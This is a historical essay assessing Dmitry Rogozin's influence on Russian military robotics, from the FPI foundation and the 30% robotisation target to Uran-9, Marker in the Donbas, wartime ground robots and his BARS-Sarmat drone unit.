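In a March 2014 interview with *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, Rogozin mentioned an android that could drive and shoot, and a combat system capable of "delivering strikes on its own". He did not elaborate, according to *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future* (Eremenko, 2014), a Moscow Times article about the first United Nations conference on autonomous weapons.

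The android was remotely controlled, so only the other system could count as an autonomous weapon, and even that depends on what "on its own" meant. The phrase could mean that the system would find its own targets, or that it would carry out a strike after a human had chosen the target, as many guided missiles do. Alexandrova's longer account of the same interview does not contain the phrase. It mentions armed robots that would track and disable targets in "automatic and semi-automatic mode", but these were to guard missile bases, and a defence ministry spokesman, not Rogozin, described them.

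Experts told Eremenko that no existing military technology could kill without direct human input. One leading Russian analyst dismissed the idea as nonsense and refused to be named. Alexander Khramchikhin of the Institute for Political and Military Analysis in Moscow thought that prototypes might already be in use at the FPI's closed testing grounds, but this was a guess, and the machines that later became public give it little support.

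In October 2016 Rogozin told students and scientists in the Siberian city of Tomsk that he feared "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine". He said the danger was not surrender to NATO. The Moscow Times' *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* presented this as a warning that robots might one day press "the red button".

Rogozin's phrase "strike back" limits his warning to retaliation. He linked it to hypersonic warheads, which he expected to change the nuclear balance. He did not explain the link, but presumably the less time a government has between detecting an attack and losing its ability to respond, the more tempted it is to let a computer respond. Yet hypersonic flight was among the fields in which Rogozin had wanted the FPI to catch up.

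At the same meeting he argued for more capable machines. TASS quoted him as saying, "We are moving towards intelligent weapons because we need them." He said the war in Syria had shown that the future belonged to robots and uncrewed aircraft, and that Russia had too few people to defend so large a territory.

A politician can consistently want a robot that fires on an enemy vehicle and insist that a human decide whether to begin or answer a nuclear war, because the stakes of nuclear war are far higher and a mistaken launch cannot be corrected. But Rogozin never seems to have said where he drew the line, and his public remarks leave it unclear whether he thought a machine on an ordinary battlefield should be allowed to choose a person to kill. If speed is a reason to automate a nuclear response, it is also a reason to automate a tank's, yet he treated speed as a danger in the nuclear case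 while promoting faster, cleverer weapons for the battlefield.

### The forecasts of Grigoriev and Davydov

The FPI's leaders made bolder predictions than their machines justified. In 2016 Grigoriev predicted "a war of operators and vehicles" in which soldiers would no longer shoot each other. According to Bendett, who quoted him at CNAS, Grigoriev also expected robots to do many different jobs in any environment.

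Davydov went further on 21 April 2020, when he told RIA Novosti that "living fighters will gradually begin to be replaced by their robotic 'brothers'" (as translated in Atherton, 2020, *Robots Will Replace Soldiers In Combat, Says Russia*). He said these robots would act faster, more accurately and more selectively than people, and that the change was inevitable if Russia did not want people to die on the battlefield.

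Grigoriev and Davydov both expected robots to replace soldiers at the front, but Grigoriev expected humans to operate them. His forecast is a larger-scale version of the 2013 "soldier of the future", and remotely controlled robots could fulfil it. Davydov's comparison of robots with people does not mention an operator. His use of "selective" suggests that robots would distinguish targets by themselves, although he may only have meant that they would have better sensors and aim than soldiers.

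Grigoriev's version has proved more accurate, though only in part. Drone operators became central to the war in Ukraine, but soldiers there still shoot at each other. Other Russian forecasts were more specific and so easier to prove wrong. Thomas reports that a 2017 article in the Russian *Army Journal* predicted robots would make up 30% of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025.

The defence ministry's policy in 2020 lay between the two forecasts. Bendett said its official position was that a human would always take part in the decision to use force, and in its tests of soldiers working with robots the human was supposed to be able to control the weapon. Yet after Syria the ministry also wanted machines that could recognise targets independently, use weapons and fight in swarms. Such machines could still wait for permission to fire, but a robot that lost its radio link to jamming would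 have to either hold its fire or shoot without permission.

Russia has since resisted making human control an international obligation. Boyko (2026), in *Военный эксперт Коротченко* in *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, relayed a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States had removed human-control provisions from a draft UN agreement on autonomous weapons. The deletions included a requirement that a person check targets chosen by an algorithm before an attack. Other outlets traced the claim to the head of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, so it may reflect one side's reading of the negotiations. But it is consistent with Russia's public position. In November 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov of the foreign ministry said that Russia saw no need for further restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *МИД: РФ не считает необходимым вводить новые ограничения для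 боевых роботов* (2026). Russia could therefore abandon the practice that Dulnev and Korablin described in 2019, in which a human decides to open fire, without breaking any new agreement.

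## How far Rogozin's sponsorship shaped Russian military robotics

Rogozin had ways to promote military robots besides the FPI. He could bring ministries and factories together through the Military-Industrial Commission, and as deputy prime minister for the defence industry he had a say in the State Armament Programme. But the defence ministry, as the customer, had its own plans.

### The Kovrov laboratory and the armament programme

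On 4 June 2013, two months before the FPI's trustees approved the "soldier of the future", Rogozin announced a laboratory for military robots at the Degtyarev arms factory in Kovrov. Members of his commission had discussed the decision with the defence ministry and the trade and industry ministry. The "battlefield robot" project would be a partnership between the state and private business, and other factories could join. Rogozin said new types of robot would justify the serious risks of the work, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia to Build Military Robots Lab* (2013).

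In May 2014 Oleg Bochkarev, the commission's deputy chairman, said that a new military robotics laboratory was "built and already functioning". The Moscow Times' *Laboratory of Killer Robots 'Already Functioning'* (2014) reported that he gave no details of its location or work. He probably meant Kovrov, but this is an inference.

It is hard to tell what the laboratory produced. The Degtyarev plant made Nerekhta, the FPI's test vehicle for AI. *Red Robots Rising* (Bendett, 2017) reported that defence ministry officials said they would start buying it after trials at the Alabino range near Moscow. If the laboratory helped to develop Nerekhta, the vehicle is the best evidence of Rogozin's influence through the commission, but there is little evidence that it did beyond the address it shared with the plant.

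His promises for the armament programme were larger and vaguer. At an arms fair in Nizhny Tagil in September 2013, he said that a nine-year programme starting in 2016 would develop robots for land, air, space and under water. He said they would use "non-traditional forms of target destruction" and that the new weapons would give Russian soldiers a fivefold advantage over potential enemies. The Moscow Times' *Rogozin Outlines Plans for New Weapons at Arms Expo* (2013) traced the language to a 1980s Soviet term for directed-energy, geophysical and wave weapons. Golts had mocked the same kinds of weapons the year before.

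Rogozin did not name any robots or give quantities in the speech. The government later postponed the programme, and its replacement began only in 2018, the year he left office. The speech is therefore good evidence of what he wanted, but not of what the ministry ordered.

His public advocacy more clearly affected how Russians and foreigners saw military robotics. According to Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022), Vadim Kozyulin, an analyst at the PIR Center in Moscow, wrote in 2017 that combat robots had become a symbol of the armed forces' revival and a promising export. Rogozin's clip of FEDOR firing two guns, published that April, fit this image well, though Bendett judged that the robot's makers had designed it mainly for civilian work.

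### The defence ministry's programme and the 30% target

The day before the Kovrov announcement, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu, Serdyukov's successor, admitted that the drones, ground robots and uncrewed submersibles that Russian industry was developing for his ministry were inferior to foreign ones. In 2014 the ministry created its own organisation to deal with the problem.

A government order of 15 February 2014 led to the Main Research and Testing Centre for Robotics, which became the ministry's lead research body in the field. In an interview from about 2016, available in translation as Military Review's *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists*, the centre's head, Sergei Popov, said that various departments had previously worked on robots without a clear common plan. The centre tested machines, examined companies' proposals and began a register of manufacturers. Shoigu led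 a commission on military robots and in October 2014 approved a programme for developing them up to 2025. Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, announced the programme that December, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014).

Rogozin may have had a part in this. He was a deputy prime minister when the government issued the February order, and he had announced his laboratory eight months earlier. But the centre, the commission and the programme all belonged to Shoigu's ministry. Bendett considered the move from scattered projects to coordinated policy the most important development in Russian military robotics. He also warned that several offices with overlapping duties might hinder each other, and the FPI was one of the new bodies he listed.

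Sergei Popov said that since 2011 the armed forces' stock of drones had grown ninefold, naval robots fourfold and ground robots threefold. He gave no totals, so the stocks may still be small. Because the figures count from 2011, they are also useless for judging Rogozin, who took office in the last days of that year, or the ministry's programme, which began three years later.

The best-known target was for robots to make up 30% of Russia's military equipment by 2025. *Metal Warriors* (2017), an article from the state outlet Sputnik, attributed it to the armed forces' own concept for developing and using robots. *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016), a post on the blog The Dragon's Tales, described it as a goal that the military pursued and the Military-Industrial Commission approved. Putin had taken over as the commission's chair in September 2014, with Rogozin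 as his deputy, so Rogozin may have helped to approve the target but probably did not set it. The 30% forecast in the *Army Journal* in 2017 came, as Thomas notes, from an S. Popov, who was most likely the head of the ministry's robotics centre.

Russia's 30% target for 2025 may have come from the United States. Allik and colleagues quote a Russian specialist who wrote in 2016 that the US armed forces expected robots to make up 30% of their combat vehicles by 2030. The matching figures could be a coincidence, but Russian planners watched American plans closely, and a deadline five years earlier would have put Russia ahead.

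Russia fell far short of the target in ground equipment. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said that industry and volunteer organisations had delivered several hundred ground robots in 2024 and that the army would receive significantly more in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025). An army with thousands of tanks and other armoured vehicles could not come close to 30% at that rate. The share would be much higher if it included every small aerial drone, but many of these fly only once and are closer to ammunition than to the equipment the planners had in mind.

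### Who built the robots that troops received

Uran-6, a remotely controlled mine-clearing machine, is probably the most useful ground robot Russia fielded before 2022. Bendett identifies it as a Russian version of the MV-4, made by the Croatian company DOK-ING. It can carry five kinds of clearing tool. Russian forces used it around Palmyra in Syria, and engineering units in the Southern Military District used it to clear mines in Chechnya, according to Allik and colleagues. Because its task was well understood and its design was foreign, developing it hardly required a foundation for high-risk research.

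Platforma-M, a small tracked robot for reconnaissance and patrols, came from the Progress research institute in Izhevsk. According to Thomas, it carries a machine gun and four anti-tank grenade launchers. The army was using it in exercises by 2017.

Uran-9 was much more ambitious. It weighs about ten tonnes and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Allik and colleagues name the arms maker Kalashnikov as its developer, while other accounts credit 766 UPTK, an engineering firm near Moscow. It did badly when the armed forces tried it in Syria in 2018. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, told a conference in St Petersburg that year that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away.

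The Russian military publicly admitted that such machines were not ready for direct combat and were better suited to fixed positions or guard duty under close supervision. It then reported changes to the Uran-9 and still bought some in 2021. They appeared briefly in that year's Zapad exercise, but there had been no news of them in combat in Ukraine by February 2023, when Bendett reviewed their history for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

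The defence ministry bought Uran-9s in 2021, but it is less clear who paid to develop the Uran-6, Uran-9 and Platforma-M. Sergei Popov said that defence companies had developed dozens of robots on their own initiative, so they may have provided some of the money. The FPI has no known part in the origins of these three machines. Its work on ground vehicles was mostly on the experimental Nerekhta and Marker, although Bendett reports that it also helped to develop a vehicle for Russia's special forces.

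That record is evidence against the idea that Rogozin's foundation equipped the army, but the FPI's job was research, and Uran-9's failures in Syria suggest that some of the foundation's research was on the right subject. A robot that can drive itself and recognise what it sees can do more when its radio link fails. Allik and colleagues discuss three remedies for lost signals: a cable (which may tangle), a relay drone, and software that lets the robot act alone. The FPI was working on the software. Yet Uran-9 went to Syria the year work on Marker began, and the army bought more Uran-9s before the Marker project was finished.

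### Marker's route to the Donbas

Army Technology dates the start of work on Marker to March 2018, two months before Rogozin moved to Roscosmos, so almost all of the development took place after he had left the government. In November 2019 an unnamed source told RIA Novosti that Marker would enter service by 2025, according to DefenseMirror's *Russian Military to get Combat Robots by 2025* (2019). In 2021 several of the vehicles drove themselves through a forest to a destination their developers had chosen.

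The FPI could evidently continue a large robotics project without Rogozin in government. He may still have helped from Roscosmos, since state media reported in January 2022 that Marker was patrolling a spaceport. Putin dismissed him from Roscosmos that July, and he went on to lead the Tsar's Wolves, a volunteer group that aimed to improve the equipment of Russian forces in Ukraine.

Rogozin held no government post when he announced on 15 January 2023 that his group would test Marker in the war. On 2 February he wrote on Telegram that the first four robots had arrived in the Donbas, where specialists were starting to load images of targets and fit anti-tank weapons (TASS, *Four Russian combat robots arrive in Donbass, says ex-space chief*). His video showed two of them coming off lorries. Army Technology reports that five platforms were developed, so he may have taken most of the fleet.

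Rogozin presented the armed version of Marker as an answer to the Abrams and Leopard tanks that Western countries had promised Ukraine. Bendett told Popular Science, in *Russia's robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*, that Marker had never gone through a known combat test, that its operators would probably steer it remotely to avoid losing it, and that the plan had "a significant PR element". He found the reconnaissance version more plausible. It could hide behind a wall and send up a drone on a power cable to 150 metres, where Rogozin expected the drone to see 15 to 20 kilometres. The Russian army had long complained of poor reconnaissance at that distance.

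Bendett concluded in his article for the Modern War Institute that the deployment probably owed more to "a crafty former bureaucrat with the right connections" than to a defence ministry trial. Russia had kept its heavier and better-protected robots at home, which supports his view. In late March Rogozin told TASS that Marker with Kornet anti-tank missiles would go straight into serial production after tests at a Russian proving ground. He also published a video of a missile hitting a mock bunker. The anti-tank version was still on a test range two months after Rogozin had promised it for the front, which also supports Bendett's view. There is no good public evidence that Marker ever destroyed a tank in Ukraine, that serial production followed, or that the army adopted the vehicle by 2025.

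### What the war changed

The war created a demand for cheap robots that neither the FPI nor the ministry had prepared to meet. A presentation by the Russian think tank ЦСР «Северо-Запад» (2026) describes the home-made production of 2022 as a forced measure, because regular structures were not ready. Technology now passed from civilian firms to the arms industry, reversing the earlier direction. Golts had complained in 2010 of a thick wall between the two sectors. Volunteers and small workshops avoided this barrier by using civilian parts.

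Bondar (2026), writing for the Washington think tank CSIS, counted 705 components relevant to AI in Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Bondar also describes drone schools that work outside the traditional state training system. Their students test new equipment at length and report to the engineers, which quickly improves machines and tactics. Rogozin had wanted the FPI to bypass the bureaucracy, which these schools did without the foundation.

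Ground robots changed too. Aerial drones made it deadly to move within dozens of kilometres of the front, so both armies needed machines to bring supplies and evacuate the wounded. Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, attributes the growing use of ground robots to these conditions and notes that they are also used for assault and combat. Armed robots have fared poorly. In the spring of 2024, Ukrainian drones destroyed three Russian vehicles carrying machine guns or grenade launchers before they could reach Ukrainian trenches near Avdiivka, according to Indian Defence Review.

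The Insider reports that Ukraine had its first companies of ground-robot operators in the first half of 2024 and that Russian forces began to catch up considerably later. The designers of the Kuryer, one of Russia's more advanced wartime models, drew on experience at the front. In October 2025, Defense One reported military analyst Jack Watling's finding that Ukraine used robots "disproportionately" more than Russia in assaults. Russian use then rose sharply over the winter, according to the Lowy Institute, and Russia is working on ground robots that can carry and launch small attack drones.

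Progress towards autonomy has been uneven. In late 2023 and early 2024, the Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, had trouble locking onto targets automatically. In one video it locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved away at the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that difficulties with machine learning led both armies to use more drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot disrupt. At least for a time, they relied on cables rather than software to address the control problem that had defeated Uran-9 in Syria. Russian drones with machine vision became more common in 2025. That year, *Роботизация поля боя*, by the Russian military scholar Vasily Burenok (2025), still proposed robots as the main remedy for the poor performance of existing ground weapons and listed scientific problems to solve first.

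### BARS-Sarmat

Rogozin's part in the war has grown since the Marker deployment. On 23 September 2023 he became a senator for the occupied part of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, according to Ukrinform's *Ex-CEO of Roscosmos becomes "senator" for occupied Zaporizhzia region*. In 2024 he formed BARS-Sarmat, a volunteer unit that tests drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment and uses them in combat. Its first members came from the Tsar's Wolves, the Archangel network of drone training centres, a private military company that had worked in Burkina Faso, and the ranks of former Wagner mercenaries, according to the Center for Journalist Investigations' *Russian «Senator» Rogozin Combined Remnants of PMC Bears, Tsar Wolves, Wagner*.

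In some ways BARS-Sarmat is closer than the FPI to what Rogozin promised in 2012, because its engineers work beside the people who use their machines. 112.ua's *Russia's New Drone Units* reported that on 16 February 2026 he announced a larger role for it in testing equipment and tactics. That spring, a Ukrainian drone regiment struck its workshops on the Sea of Azov. Ukrinform's *Ukraine's USFs strike facilities of key Russian drone developer* reported that the regiment described the unit as having up to a brigade's strength and being among the most dangerous of its kind. The regiment had an interest in making its target sound important, but Ukrainian military intelligence had given a similar account of the unit's work in *"Barsik" Drone Unit Eliminated* (2025).

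Rogozin still commanded BARS-Sarmat in July 2026, when the Russian news site Bloknot published his footage of the unit shooting down long-range Ukrainian drones. The unit is part of the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones and other robots that Russia formed in the autumn of 2025. Putin chose Colonel General Denis Lyamin to command the branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Putin selects commander to lead new drone warfare branch of Russian military*. Rogozin admitted that Russia was losing ground in drone warfare and that its troops were advancing only "with enormous difficulty and at a colossal cost", the Kyiv Post reported.

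### Architect or promoter

The case for Rogozin as an architect of Russian military robotics rests mainly on events from 2012 to 2014. Within three years of his taking office, Russia had a foundation for risky research, a robotics laboratory, a ministry research centre and a programme running to 2025. He had championed the foundation and announced the laboratory before the ministry set up its own bodies. He also made robots a political subject while the defence minister was admitting that Russia's were inferior, and he gave officials who wanted money for robots an ally close to Putin.

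Russia also had reasons to want military robots that had nothing to do with Rogozin. Nadibaidze points to its very long border, a shrinking supply of soldiers, a defence budget much smaller than America's or China's, rivalry with the United States and the wish for recognition as a great power. Rogozin used several of these arguments, but they were common among Russian officials and remained persuasive after he left. In 2019 two Russian writers argued in a military weekly that the country should stop trying to catch up in everything and concentrate on a few key trends, which is nearly what he had told *National Defense* in 2012. He may have spread the idea, but it would be hard to prove that it came from him.

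Rogozin's sponsorship probably had little effect on the robots Russian soldiers use today. He can take considerable credit for FEDOR and some for Marker, which grew out of the foundation he had championed, but neither became standard army equipment. The Defence Ministry and industry produced Uran-6, Uran-9 and Platforma-M, and the Kuryer was developed in response to the war. Without Rogozin, the ministry would probably have started its programme anyway, perhaps a year or two later.
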